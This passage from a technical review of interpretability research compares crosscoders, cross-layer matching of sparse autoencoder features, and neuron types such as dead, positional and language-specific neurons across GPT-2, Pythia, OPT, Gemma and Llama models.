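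which runs from 1, when a single layer accounts for everything, to 8, when all layers count equally. They computed it in two ways. For "norm coherence", s_l is the decoder norm at layer l. For "functional coherence", they replaced layer l with zeros in the encoder's input, and s_l is the average relative change in the feature's activation.

In Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7, while functional coherence averaged about 2. The decoder norms suggest that features are present almost equally at all eight layers, but the features' activation depends on about two. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers, and that decoder norms hide this failure.

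Their measurements support a narrower conclusion, because functional coherence depends on which layers the crosscoder uses to detect a feature, and the model may have the feature at other layers too. If a feature is equally strong at all eight layers, the encoder can detect it from one of them and ignore the others. Functional coherence can therefore be low even when all eight layers share the feature.

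High norm coherence doesn't prove that layers share a feature either. When there is no penalty, the decoder can reduce its error by giving a feature that detects digits at one layer some strength at every layer, because the stream at every layer looks different on digits than on other tokens. Demou and colleagues list a digit detector with a functional coherence of 1.0 and a norm coherence of 5.8. Removing the older penalty, which can make shared features look local, can therefore make mere correlation look like sharing.

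Their own design, the factorized masked crosscoder, changes two things. It stacks the weight matrices of all layers into one three-dimensional array and builds every entry from smaller shared components:

E_(j,i,l) = Tr(A_j B_i C_l)

Here j is a coordinate of the stream, i a feature and l a layer. A_j, B_i and C_l are small matrices, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. Because every feature uses the same C_l, the weights at different layers are no longer independent. The second change hides each layer from the encoder with 5% probability during training, but the decoder must still reconstruct it. A feature that depends on one layer then fails whenever that layer is hidden.

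In Pythia-410M, functional coherence roughly doubled when Demou and colleagues combined the two changes, but the factorisation alone had no such effect. Features with high coherence represented concepts such as US states and cities, verbs of advocacy and words for negative emotions, while those with low coherence responded to digits, brackets and fragments of words. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model judged that 3,319 features from the modified crosscoder represented meaningful concepts, compared with 405 from the standard one. Demou and colleagues do not consider that model fully reliable at this task, and their main results come from one training run per model.

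Because the training rewards features for depending on several layers, finding such features does not by itself show that the model is organised this way. When the researchers raised the probability of hiding a layer from 0 to 10% in Pythia-410M, functional coherence rose from about 2 to about 4. The number of layers a feature spans therefore depends partly on a setting the experimenter chooses.

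In the same experiment, masking raised the reconstruction error by only about 5%, from 3.17 to 3.32 in the paper's units. When one layer is hidden, the others evidently contain most of what the encoder uses, so the middle layers of this model hold much of the same information. But the masked crosscoders did worse when the researchers used the single best feature to classify texts, for example by news topic or language. Hiding each layer with a 5% probability lowered the average score by 5 to 9 points across the four models. Some of the most useful features seem to depend on only a few layers, and they become less useful when training forces them to depend on more.

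## Features found separately in each layer and then matched

A crosscoder is trained on all layers together, so its training objective influences which features look shared. The alternative is to train a separate SAE on each layer, then match features across layers. If a feature at layer 5 has a close counterpart at layer 6, the two layers plausibly share it. If it has no close counterpart, layer 6 may lack the feature, or its SAE may have split similar activations into different features.

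### Matching by activity and matching by weights

One way to match features is to run text through the model and compare when they fire. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, did this for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, using 10 million tokens and an SAE of 24,576 features per layer. That gives more than six billion pairs of features in neighbouring layers. For each pair they computed the Pearson correlation between the two activations. They also computed three measures that depend only on whether a feature is active, which they defined as reaching at least 20% of its maximum:

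- Necessity: when the later feature is active, how often is the earlier one active too?
- Sufficiency: when the earlier feature is active, how often is the later one active too?
- Jaccard similarity: the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is.

Suppose a feature at layer 4 is active on 200 tokens, and a feature at layer 5 is active on 50 of those and nowhere else. Necessity is 1, while sufficiency and Jaccard similarity are both 0.25. The later feature looks like a narrower version of the earlier one. For an exact copy, all three would be 1.

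The other way is to compare the weights of the SAEs, which requires no text. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, start from the idea that two layers' dictionaries may list similar features in a different order. They look for the reordering π that minimises

Σ_i ‖d_i^A − d_π(i)^B‖²

where d_i^A is the decoder vector of feature i at layer A. Each vector appears exactly once in the sum, so the squared lengths add up to the same total for every π. Minimising the distances is therefore the same as maximising the sum of the dot products, in which longer vectors count for more. Balagansky and colleagues included the encoder weights as well, but found that decoder weights alone worked about as well and encoder weights alone worked poorly.

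Here is a made-up example with three features per layer and decoder vectors of length one, so the dot products are cosines:

| Layer 5 | X (layer 6) | Y (layer 6) | Z (layer 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Spanish text | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Digits | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

If each feature were matched to its nearest neighbour, French and Spanish would both match Y. The best one-to-one matching pairs French with Y, Spanish with X and digits with Z, for a total of 2.00. Digits and Z have little in common and are paired only because nothing else is left, so a permutation always needs a cut-off for what counts as a real match. One-to-one matching also cannot show features merging. If Y responded to Romance languages in general, it would still be matched to French alone.

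In the SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues used, for Google's Gemma 2 2B, each feature has a threshold θ and stays at zero until its input exceeds θ. These thresholds grow with depth, as does the norm of the residual stream. Multiplying a feature's decoder vector by θ and dividing its encoder weights by θ leaves the SAE's output unchanged and makes the length of the decoder vector reflect the feature's scale. Matching the rescaled vectors gave better results, as measured both by distance and by a language model's comparison of the features' descriptions.

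### Features that pass through, combine or specialise

Balcells and colleagues say that a feature in GPT-2 small "passes through" if its correlation with some feature in the next layer is at least 0.95. One feature for panic passes through repeatedly from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. But by this standard, more than half of the features at each layer appear or disappear, rising to about 80% in the later layers.

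The 0.95 cut-off is strict, so that result may not mean that neighbouring layers differ greatly in kind. The researchers chose it by looking at pairs of machine-written explanations and narrowing down the correlation at which the two seemed equivalent. If a feature has a correlation of 0.90 with its successor, one feature is counted as disappearing and another as appearing, although the two fire in nearly the same places.

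Some features with no single counterpart look like combinations of features from the layer before. A layer-2 feature for Estonia almost never fires unless two layer-1 features also fire, one for the Baltic region and one for place names with a focus on Estonia (necessity is at least 0.999 for both). Balcells and colleagues compare this to an AND gate. When either of two layer-0 features for different uses of "Life", such as "MetLife Stadium", fires, a general "Life" feature at layer 1 almost always fires too, which resembles an OR gate.

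These measures test only necessity, but an AND gate must also fire whenever both inputs are active. A simpler possibility in the Estonia case is that the layer-2 feature is a cleaner copy of the layer-1 feature that already focused on Estonia. The Baltic feature would be active alongside it anyway, because Estonia is a Baltic country.

Other features become more specialised. A layer-2 feature detects the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related feature at layer 4 responds to evidence in court. A layer-5 feature detects "special" in several contexts, and a layer-7 feature detects "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officials. These are selected examples, and the paper does not report how often features specialise.

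Balcells and colleagues also checked whether features that seemed to disappear were still in the stream but missing from the next layer's dictionary. They took the part of the next layer's activations that its SAE failed to reconstruct, measured how much of it lay along the lost feature's direction, and found no sign of the missing features. An incomplete dictionary is therefore a less likely explanation, but the test would miss a feature whose direction had changed or one that the next dictionary had split among several entries. The researchers suggest splitting and merging as possible explanations.

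### Dictionaries for the same layer also disagree

The baseline for unmatched features comes from comparing two dictionaries trained on the same layer with different random seeds. In Llama 3 8B, Paulo and Belrose found close counterparts for only 30% of features. In the smaller Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features fitted to the output of one MLP, the figure was 42%. They required both the encoder and decoder vectors to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

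Training more dictionaries helped only a little. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so they were not simply noise. An SAE seems to find one of many possible sets of features, so another run could easily miss a feature that this one found.

Suppose that 35% of features match between neighbouring layers, and 42% match between two dictionaries for the same layer. The rate between layers is then 35/42, or 83%, of the same-layer rate. The difference between layers could therefore account for a 17% drop in matching, whereas counting every unmatched feature as specific to its layer would give 65%. This assumes that the features dictionaries find reliably are as likely to persist across layers as the others, which may be false.

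The baseline also depends on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with an older design that uses ReLU and a sparsity penalty than with one that keeps a fixed number of active features. They cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which more than 90% of features matched across seeds, using the older design with smaller dictionaries. The right baseline for Balcells and colleagues' GPT-2 results could therefore be much higher than 42%. Without it, we can't tell how much of the turnover at each layer comes from the model.

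Agreement between seeds was also lower in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle layers. A cross-layer comparison could therefore find fewer matches at both ends of a model even if the model's features changed no faster there.

### Few good matches in the early layers of Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues used a language model to compare the written descriptions of matched features and label each pair as the same, possibly the same or different. It labeled hardly any pairs the same before layer 10, but the share then began to rise. The probability that matched features fire together was also lower in the early layers but did not fall to zero.

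Their main explanation is that the early SAEs differ in sparsity. The average number of active features is 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68 in layers 0 to 5, and one-to-one matching works badly when one dictionary uses twice as many features as the next. When the researchers chose SAEs with more even sparsity, the matched features reconstructed the next layer better. But matches remain rare up to layer 10, even though the average stays between 68 and 77 from layer 5 to layer 10, so uneven sparsity cannot be the whole reason. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early features may respond to more unrelated things, which would make them harder to describe.

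The descriptions can also mislead. Balcells and colleagues found two features in GPT-2 with a correlation of 0.99, but one was described as referring to padding and the other to objects with flat surfaces. Both responded to the word "pad". A judge who saw only the descriptions would probably have called the features different.

The positive results in later layers show mainly that a single later layer changes the stream little. Balagansky and colleagues skipped one layer at a time, translating the features before it into their matches after it and reconstructing the stream from those matches. From layer 10 onward, this did little damage to the model's predictions. They also tested a baseline without matching, in which they reconstructed the stream before the skipped layer with its own SAE and passed that on. Matching did worse than this baseline in earlier layers and reached its level only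 in later ones.

Here too, the reconstruction from matched features depended on sparsity. In a test of five sparsity levels on layers 20 and 21, it was best with about 70 active features. With fewer, the SAEs lost too much information, and with more than 100, the matching became less reliable.

Another problem with the Gemma results is that all the SAEs in this collection started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose, who learned this from researchers at Google DeepMind, think the successful matches probably depend on it. The shared seed could have led the dictionaries to learn similar sets of features. It did not simply keep each feature at the same position in every dictionary, because Balagansky and colleagues got large errors when they left the features in their original order. Repeating the experiment with a different seed for each layer would settle whether the matches depend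 on the shared seed.

### Matching features can have different causes

A later feature can match an earlier one because the residual stream carried it forward, because the layer strengthened it, or because the layer computed something that happens to fire in the same places. Laptev and colleagues try to separate these cases by also comparing each feature with features in the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP. A feature that resembles one in the MLP's output but none in the earlier residual stream is a good candidate for a new feature.

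Removing features is a more direct test. When Balcells and colleagues removed the earlier feature of a pair, the later feature changed more on average if the two were strongly correlated, but the size of the change was only weakly related to the correlation. The test can miss a real cause if a similar feature has the same effect as the one removed.

In Pythia-160M, Droste and colleagues matched MLP features with features in the resulting stream that had a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). Removing the MLP feature strongly affected its match in 70.2% of the 3,211 cases. Similarity between the earlier stream feature and the resulting feature was a much weaker predictor of strong effects. In Gemma-3-4B, the 30,000 candidates whose MLP feature was most similar to the resulting feature included 68.2% of the strong effects found, while the 30,000 with the most similar earlier stream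 feature included only 13.8%.

An earlier feature can affect a later one without resembling it. In a smaller experiment on Pythia-160M, removing the residual stream feature strongly changed the paired MLP feature in 91.9% of 4,096 highly ranked pairs. The stream feature may trigger an MLP feature that writes in a different direction.

### Training dictionaries to correspond

Instead of matching finished dictionaries, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train each layer's features to predict those of the next layer. The method, S2S, has two phases. In the first, each layer's dictionary uses 64 active features to predict the next layer's stream. The second phase allows only 32 and works backwards from the last layer. At each step, the next layer's encoder, now frozen, converts the predicted stream into predicted features,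 and training reduces the error

‖ẑ_(t+1) − z_(t+1)‖²

where z_(t+1) stands for the features that the encoder finds in the real stream and ẑ_(t+1) for the predicted ones.

Kaneko and colleagues measure correspondence by multiplying the next layer's encoder matrix by the current layer's decoder matrix, which shows how strongly each feature would excite each feature one layer later. They calculate what share of a feature's total connection strength comes from its five strongest connections. GPT-2 small has 12,288 features per layer in this experiment, so an even spread would give a share of 0.0004. A second measure, R², is the fraction of the variation in the next layer's feature scores that a linear function of the current layer's scores can predict.

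The researchers tested S2S against seven other methods on three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The table shows averages over the eight models for four of the methods. An e2e-SAE is an SAE trained to preserve the model's final predictions. The last column shows how much removing a layer's most active features changes the model's output.

| Method | Share of top five successors | R² | Effect of removal |
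|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.221 | 0.309 | 0.086 |
| e2e-SAE | 0.318 | 0.342 | 0.185 |
| Crosscoder | 0.366 | 0.415 | 0.167 |
| S2S | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.216 |

S2S had the best correspondence in every model, but Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to what its training rewards, so they included several controls. Using the current stream unchanged to predict the next one gave an R² of 0.323, about the same as for separate SAEs. Most of the correspondence between independently trained dictionaries could therefore come from the stream changing little from one layer to the next. Another control learned a direct map from one layer's features to the next. It raised the top-five share to 0.766, but R² was only 0.309, so concentrated connections alone are poor evidence of a match.

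In the most informative control, on GPT-2 Large, Kaneko and colleagues continued training the same dictionaries after the first phase with the same schedule, but kept predicting the next layer's stream instead of its features. These dictionaries left 13.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 14.2% for S2S, but their top-five share was only 0.314, compared with 0.545 for S2S. Two sets of dictionaries can therefore describe a model almost equally well but differ greatly in how closely their layers correspond, so a poor match between separately trained SAEs is weak evidence that the layers themselves have different features.

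The removal experiments are less circular. Kaneko and colleagues removed the one, two, four or eight most active features at one layer and measured the change in the model's predictions. Removing S2S features had the largest effect in seven of the eight models, while e2e-SAE features had the largest effect in Pythia-160M. In GPT-2 Large, removing the most active S2S features had 1.52 times the effect of removing other features with matched activation, compared with 1.37 times for e2e-SAE. These results show that the features affect the output, but they do not test the correspondences, which would require removing a feature at one layer and checking its partner at the next.

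Kaneko and colleagues also tried one encoder for all layers, with a separate decoder for each. Of all the methods, it had the lowest average R², 0.281, and removing its features had the smallest effect. A shared encoder should do well if features keep the same directions throughout the model, so its poor performance fits the drift that Lindsey and colleagues saw with crosscoders.

### Chains of matches

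Most of these results concern neighbouring layers. To see how far a match extends, Balagansky and colleagues matched features in layers 10, 12 and 20 of Gemma 2 with features in all later layers. The similarity between the descriptions of matched features declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. The researchers also compared matching distant layers directly with chaining the matches between neighbouring layers. Chaining worked adequately over short distances but diverged from direct matching over longer ones.

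Matching errors add up when a feature is traced through several layers. In a preliminary test of 50 features at layer 17 of GPT-2 Large, Kaneko and colleagues had a language model judge whether each feature and its strongest successor represented the same concept. The model judged the concept to be the same for 72% of S2S pairs, 48% of e2e-SAE pairs and 2% of random pairs. If 72% held at every step, independently of earlier steps, only 27% of features would keep the same concept through four steps.

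Kaneko and colleagues followed 20 S2S chains over four steps, and the average share of a feature's strongest successor fell only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.24. But this average measures each step separately, so it could stay constant even if the last feature in a chain were unrelated to the first. In individual chains, a feature for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" had a clear successor at each layer from 14 to 17, a feature for speech split into one for content and one for attribution, and a feature for local syntax gradually lost its successor.

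*Cross-Layer Feature Alignment and Steering in Large Language Models* traces a feature whose meaning shifts across layers. The feature emerges around layer 7 and concerns particle physics throughout, but moves from experiments and measurements towards gauge theories and symmetries. Each step looks like a difference in degree, though comparing the two ends directly could suggest a difference in kind.

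### One dictionary for several neighbouring layers

If features persist over a few layers, neighbouring layers should be able to share a dictionary. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) measured the angles between the activation vectors of different layers, grouped the most similar layers and trained one SAE per group. In three Pythia models, this cut training compute by up to half and made reconstruction slightly worse. With the same compute, though, the grouped SAEs did better than smaller SAEs trained separately on every layer, leaving 10.8%, 13.8% and 18.2% of the variance unexplained in the 160M, 410M and 1B models, against 11.5%, 14.6% and 18.8%.

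Ghilardi and colleagues also divided the layers into evenly spaced groups, without regard to similarity. If there were sharp boundaries between blocks of layers, ignoring them should leave much more variance unexplained. The unexplained variance rose only to 11.4%, 14.5% and 18.9%, and in Pythia-160M the evenly spaced groups preserved the model's predictions better than the similarity-based ones. These results are more consistent with gradual change than with a few distinct blocks. The exception was the last layer, which had a consistently different pattern of reconstruction error. The researchers left it out of the groups and trained a separate SAE for it.

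## Neuron types identified by what activates them

The features a study finds depend partly on the dictionary it trains, whereas the model's architecture fixes which MLP neurons each layer has. To find types among these neurons, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record when each neuron fires, and score it for some property, such as how much more often it fires on French than on other languages. They then choose a cut-off, call the neurons beyond it "French neurons", and count them in each layer. A cut-off can produce such a group even when the scores are continuous, so showing that a type is real requires other evidence.

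### Dead neurons, n-gram detectors and positional neurons

The classic case for distinct types comes from Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They studied OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either at exactly zero or active, and the researchers used only this yes-or-no information. They described three types:

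- A dead neuron never fires on a varied collection of more than 20 million tokens, which included encyclopedia articles, code, court opinions and medical abstracts.
- An n-gram detector fires on a few particular tokens, or short sequences of tokens, and on almost nothing else. For single tokens, one to five tokens must account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations, and the neuron must fire at least 95% of the time when one of them appears.
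- A positional neuron fires according to where a token stands in the text. The mutual information between position and firing must be above 0.05.

Only the "dead" category is all-or-none by definition, and even then, whether a neuron counts as dead depends on how much text is tested. A neuron that fires on average once in 20 million tokens has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of that size. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. N-gram detectors are defined by cut-offs, but these are so strict that a neuron has to behave almost like a switch to meet them.

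The positional type rests on a cut-off in a continuous score:

I = (1/T) Σ_p [ q_p log(q_p / q) + (1 − q_p) log((1 − q_p) / (1 − q)) ]

Here q_p is how often the neuron fires at position p, and q is its average over all T = 2,048 positions. With natural logarithms, a neuron that always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second scores 0.69. A neuron that fires on 30% of tokens in the first half and 70% in the second scores 0.08 and passes, even though its firing must also depend on something besides position. But a neuron that fires only on the first ten tokens of every text scores 0.03 and fails, even though its firing depends entirely on position. The cut-off therefore does not separate neurons that depend only on position from the rest. Voita and colleagues partly make up for this by labelling neurons "strong" if they are always on or always off over whole ranges of positions.

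Dead neurons show the sharpest depth pattern. In the 66B model, they make up more than 70% of some layers in the first half of the network, while almost every neuron in the second half fires at some point. The number of positional neurons peaks twice, once in roughly the first third of the layers and again, less strongly, in the rest.

Token detectors are also concentrated in the first half of the layers, and the 66B model has 5,351 of them. Each layer covers at most about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover more than 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers below it do not. So these layers perform the same kind of operation on different features. For more than 80% of the detectors, the output also points away from the tokens that trigger them, so they remove information about the current token while promoting likely next ones. This supports the suggestion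 by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues that some neurons erase information from the residual stream.

Larger OPT models have more dead neurons and more token detectors, and their live neurons fire less often. In smaller models, the number of token detectors rises over the early layers and then falls, while models from 13B upward have many from the first layer. The number of three-token sequences with their own detector jumps at 30B.

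Positional neurons differ between smaller and larger models. In models below 6.7B parameters, the most common type switches on and off repeatedly along the text. In the second layer of the 125M model, ten of these oscillating neurons together cover all positions, and none is redundant. The larger models lack this type, and their positional neurons respond to broader ranges of positions. In a 125M model that the researchers trained themselves, the oscillating neurons were absent after 50,000 and 150,000 training batches but present after 300,000.

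The 350M model has no dead neurons, and its neurons do not respond to small sets of tokens as those in the other models do. It applies LayerNorm after the attention and MLP parts, whereas the other models apply it before. Voita and colleagues think this difference is responsible. If so, two of the three neuron types result from particular design choices and do not develop in every transformer.

### How much of each layer is in use

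A dead neuron is the extreme case of activation sparsity, in which most neurons in a layer are at zero most of the time. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, tracked sparsity through training in a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons per layer. They counted the neurons active on a single token and those active at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens.

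| Layer | Active on a given token | Active in the batch | Active in the first batch of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 13.3% | 97.0% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 79.3% | 93.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 71.0% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 73.0% | 89.0% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 86.1% | 88.2% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 95.6% | 87.5% |

The first layer uses a typical number of neurons on a single token, but over the batch it uses less than a fifth as many as any other layer. In the last column, which serves as a null baseline from the start of training, the first layer uses the most neurons. Training therefore produces the contrast between the layers.

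The neurons that remain in use in the first layer also fire unusually often. Wild and Anderson ranked the neurons that fire at least once in a 512-token sequence by firing frequency. The neuron at the 65th percentile fires on 31% of the tokens in the first layer, and on about 3% or less in every other layer. In OPT, by contrast, live neurons fire least often in the layers with the most dead neurons. Both studies find many unused neurons early in the network, but their results differ on how often the remaining neurons fire, so "sparse early layers" is not one established pattern.

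Wild and Anderson also tested whether the silent neurons matter. At step 50,000 of a million, they took a single batch and permanently switched off every neuron that had not fired in it, about 30% of the total. Accuracy over the rest of training did not change measurably. When they switched off the same share of neurons at random, performance collapsed. The silent neurons therefore differ in function from the others, in that the model can do without them.

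The gap between the first layer and the rest is less robust. With a peak learning rate of 0.003, which gave the best performance, the first layer used 13.3% of its neurons and the next lowest layer used 71.0%. At 0.001, they used 37.4% and 55.8%, so the gap shrank from 58 percentage points to 18. In a 14-layer model, a middle layer also used a very small share of its neurons.

### Models with gated activations

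Both of these studies cover only ReLU models, and both papers list this as a limitation. Many newer models, including Llama 3.1, use a gated MLP, in which two matrices read from the stream:

z_j = SiLU(g_j · x) × (u_j · x)

The vectors g_j and u_j are neuron j's two sets of input weights. SiLU is a smooth function that turns negative inputs into small negative numbers instead of zero. A neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero in a model that uses SiLU, so "dead" is no longer an all-or-none category and needs a cut-off, as the other types do.

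*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often activations are positive in each layer of two gated models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the SiLU part is positive 38% of the time in the first layer, 16% in layer 17 and 48% in the last layer. The product z is positive almost exactly half the time in every layer. So whether the layers seem to differ depends on whether one counts the SiLU part or z as the neuron's activation.

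The low point in the middle of the network does not match OPT, where activity is low in the early layers. But these figures are averages over all the neurons in a layer, and most of those neurons could be inactive without the average showing it. The figures therefore neither confirm nor rule out something like dead neurons in gated models. Wild and Anderson find it encouraging that other researchers converted models with smooth activations to ReLU with brief retraining and found them highly sparse. That suggests the original models had a similar underlying organisation, though the retraining could have produced some of the sparsity.

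### Neurons scored by what they predict

Instead of asking when a neuron fires, one can ask what its activity reveals about the text. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, did this for the encoders of two models, T5 and Switch Transformer. An encoder is the part of such a model that reads the input. They used 576 yes-or-no tests in three groups:

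- Semantic function: 529 tests of which of two senses a word has in a sentence.
- Knowledge function: 39 tests, one for each type of relation, of whether a statement of fact is correct.
- Task function: eight tests from standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

A neuron's value for a sentence is its highest activation on any token. The researchers rank the sentences by this value and compute the average precision. Suppose the first and third of four ranked sentences are positive examples. The precision is 1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, since two of the top three are positive, and the average is 0.83. A neuron can also be informative if its values are low on the positive examples, so the researchers repeat the calculation with the ranking reversed and keep the better result. A score of about 0.5 means the neuron is useless for the test, and 1 means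 it is perfect.

For each test, Zhang and colleagues selected the highest-scoring neuron in each layer. These neurons scored much higher in trained models than in untrained ones, so picking the best of thousands does not fully explain their high scores. The best scores for the task function rose with depth, while those for the semantic and knowledge functions hardly varied.

The layers seem to differ in degree, because every layer has neurons that predict word senses and facts about equally well. However, the best neurons in later layers may only be detecting information that earlier layers added to the residual stream. The best neuron's score also doesn't show how many neurons in a layer predict well.

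The researchers selected the top 1% of neurons in each layer for each test and measured how much the selections overlapped. This cut-off produces a group for every test, so the evidence for specialised groups has to come from the overlap. Two random selections would share about 1% of their neurons, and selections in untrained models shared about that many. In trained models, tests of the same function shared many more neurons than tests of different functions, which suggests that groups of specialised neurons exist. But selections for different functions also overlapped more than expected by chance, especially for knowledge and tasks, so some neurons serve several functions and the groups are not fully separate.

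Zhang and colleagues then divided each MLP layer of T5 into 16 clusters of correlated neurons. They counted a cluster as specialised in a function if it contained significantly more of the top-scoring neurons for that function than expected by chance. For the semantic function, 33.8% of clusters were specialised, compared with 1.6% of random clusters in an untrained model. But 25.2% of random clusters in the trained model were also specialised, because the same neurons often scored highly on many tests. Most of the apparent clustering by semantic function would therefore appear however the neurons were grouped. The evidence of real clusters is better for the knowledge function (21.4% against 6.1%) and the task function (12.0% against 0.7%).

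The clusters also matter to the model's performance. When the researchers added noise to the top-scoring 10% of clusters in the last four layers, about 3% of all clusters in the model, T5 fell to random guessing on language tasks. When they disturbed more than 6% of the neurons, disturbing whole clusters did more damage than disturbing the same share of individual neurons, chosen either by score or at random.

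### Two methods, two sets of language neurons

Language-specific neurons allow a stricter test of whether a population is real, because researchers have looked for them in the same model with different methods. The most widely used score is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each language k, it takes the share r_k of tokens on which the neuron's activation is positive, divides by the total over all languages to get p_k, and computes

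LAPE = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

A low LAPE value means that the neuron fires mostly in one or two languages. With seven languages, a neuron that fires on 30% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each other language scores 0.75. A neuron that fires equally often in all seven scores 1.95, the maximum. A neuron that is always positive also scores 1.95, even if its activation is far stronger in French, because LAPE does not measure activation strength.

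The distribution-aware method from 2026 also uses how strongly a neuron activates. For each pair of languages, it measures how much the distributions of the neuron's activations overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. It selects a neuron if its activations for one language, or a small group of languages, overlap little with those for all the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, this overlap can be as high as 0.40, so a "French neuron" can still have considerable overlap between French and Spanish.

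At layer 3 of Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selects 90 neurons, and the distribution-aware method selects 91 as specific to a single language. Only 34 neurons are in both sets, so similar counts in a layer are no evidence that two studies have found the same neurons. In the whole model, the sets contain 4,587 and 2,972 neurons and share 989. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 30, so the overlap is clearly not due to chance.

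The size of the sets also reveals little about the model. The 4,587 neurons are 1% of the 458,752 in Llama-3.1-8B because the researchers chose to keep the 1% with the lowest LAPE scores. Keeping 2% would have doubled the number labeled as language neurons.

Some of the disagreement comes from what the methods look for:

- For English, LAPE finds 61 neurons and the distribution-aware method 188. About 70% of the 188 have a negative average activation on English text, and a score that counts only positive activations tends to miss such neurons.
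- For Chinese, the numbers are 715 and 27. The distribution-aware method puts most Chinese neurons in a separate category because they respond similarly to another language, usually Japanese.

"Language-specific" therefore refers to at least two properties: firing mainly in one language, and having an unusual range of activations in one language. If language neurons were a kind sharply separated from other neurons, the two properties should pick out largely the same neurons. They don't, which counts against treating either set as a kind, though a smaller kind could still exist among the neurons that have both properties. The selection is much more stable when only the details of the measure change. Replacing the overlap measure with three closely related ones gave nearly the same set, with 92% to 99% of the neurons in either set appearing in both. For two measures that also give weight to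 large activations, the figures were only 47% and 58%.

Which neurons count as language-specific also depends on which languages are tested. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) reports 290 neurons in the same model that count as specific to both Swedish and Danish, about three quarters of each language's total. If the researchers had tested Swedish without its close relatives, many of these neurons would have looked specific to Swedish alone.

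### A U-shape or a late peak

The two papers describe the distribution of language neurons across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B differently. Gurgurov and colleagues applied LAPE to 21 languages and found the neurons concentrated in layers 17 to 28, with a peak at layers 27 and 28 and few before layer 16. They contrast this with earlier reports of language neurons in both early and late layers. The 2026 paper, which used seven languages, describes a U-shape, with neurons concentrated at both ends of the model. Its counts for each quarter of the model add up as follows:

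| Layers | LAPE | Distribution-aware, single language | In both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 216 | 153 | 47 |
| 8–15 | 204 | 66 | 18 |
| 16–23 | 1,090 | 361 | 190 |
| 24–31 | 3,077 | 2,392 | 734 |

Two thirds of the LAPE neurons are in the last quarter of the layers, with a peak at layer 28. The first quarter has barely more than the second, with a small bump at layer 3 that Gurgurov and colleagues also saw. The two papers therefore agree about this model more than their descriptions suggest. The U-shape is much clearer in SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model with 36 layers, where LAPE selects 540 neurons in the first nine layers and 93 in the next nine.

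Both methods find language neurons in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so by this measure the layers differ in degree. The range is very wide, however, from two LAPE neurons in layer 1 to 691 in layer 28.

### What removing the neurons adds

Selected neurons might respond to a language without affecting how the model handles it. To check this, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Doing this to the single-language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B raised the prediction error by 1.198 on average in their own language and by 0.006 in the others.

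As a control, the researchers shifted the activations of an equal number of random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. The error rose by only 0.013, both in the target language and in the others. This shows that the size of the shift alone did not cause the damage, and that the selected neurons matter for particular languages.

The researchers also tested the shared and unshared neurons separately.

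| Neurons selected by | Number | Error increase in target language | Error increase in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
| Distribution-aware method only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 |
| LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |

Neurons selected by both methods have the largest effect per neuron and the most selective effect. But removing the neurons that LAPE misses also does substantial damage, so the overlap does not contain the whole population. Removing all 2,972 distribution-aware neurons raises the error by 1.198, more than twice the sum of the increases from removing the two groups separately. Each group probably compensates partly for the loss of the other, so removing either alone understates its importance.

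The result can also depend on how one removes a neuron. Setting the 188 English neurons to zero raised the error on English by 0.011, while replacing their activations with their average on other languages raised it by 1.466. These neurons are normally close to zero on English text, so setting them to zero changes little.

The selected neurons could matter more than random ones without being a separate kind. If language preference varied continuously, the most extreme 1% of neurons would still matter more than a random 1%. Loosening the cut-off is more informative. In SmolLM3-3B, moving it from 1.5% to 5% increased the selection from 3,885 to 12,444 neurons, including those shared by several languages, but the damage from removing the single-language neurons rose only from 1.47 to 1.64. Most of the effect therefore comes from the most extreme neurons, though the added ones contribute something.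 This could reflect a distinct core surrounded by weaker neurons, or a continuous decline. Removing successive, equal-sized bands of neurons would help to distinguish the two, because the damage should drop suddenly at the edge of a distinct core.

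## Neurons that recur across models, and how they change with scale

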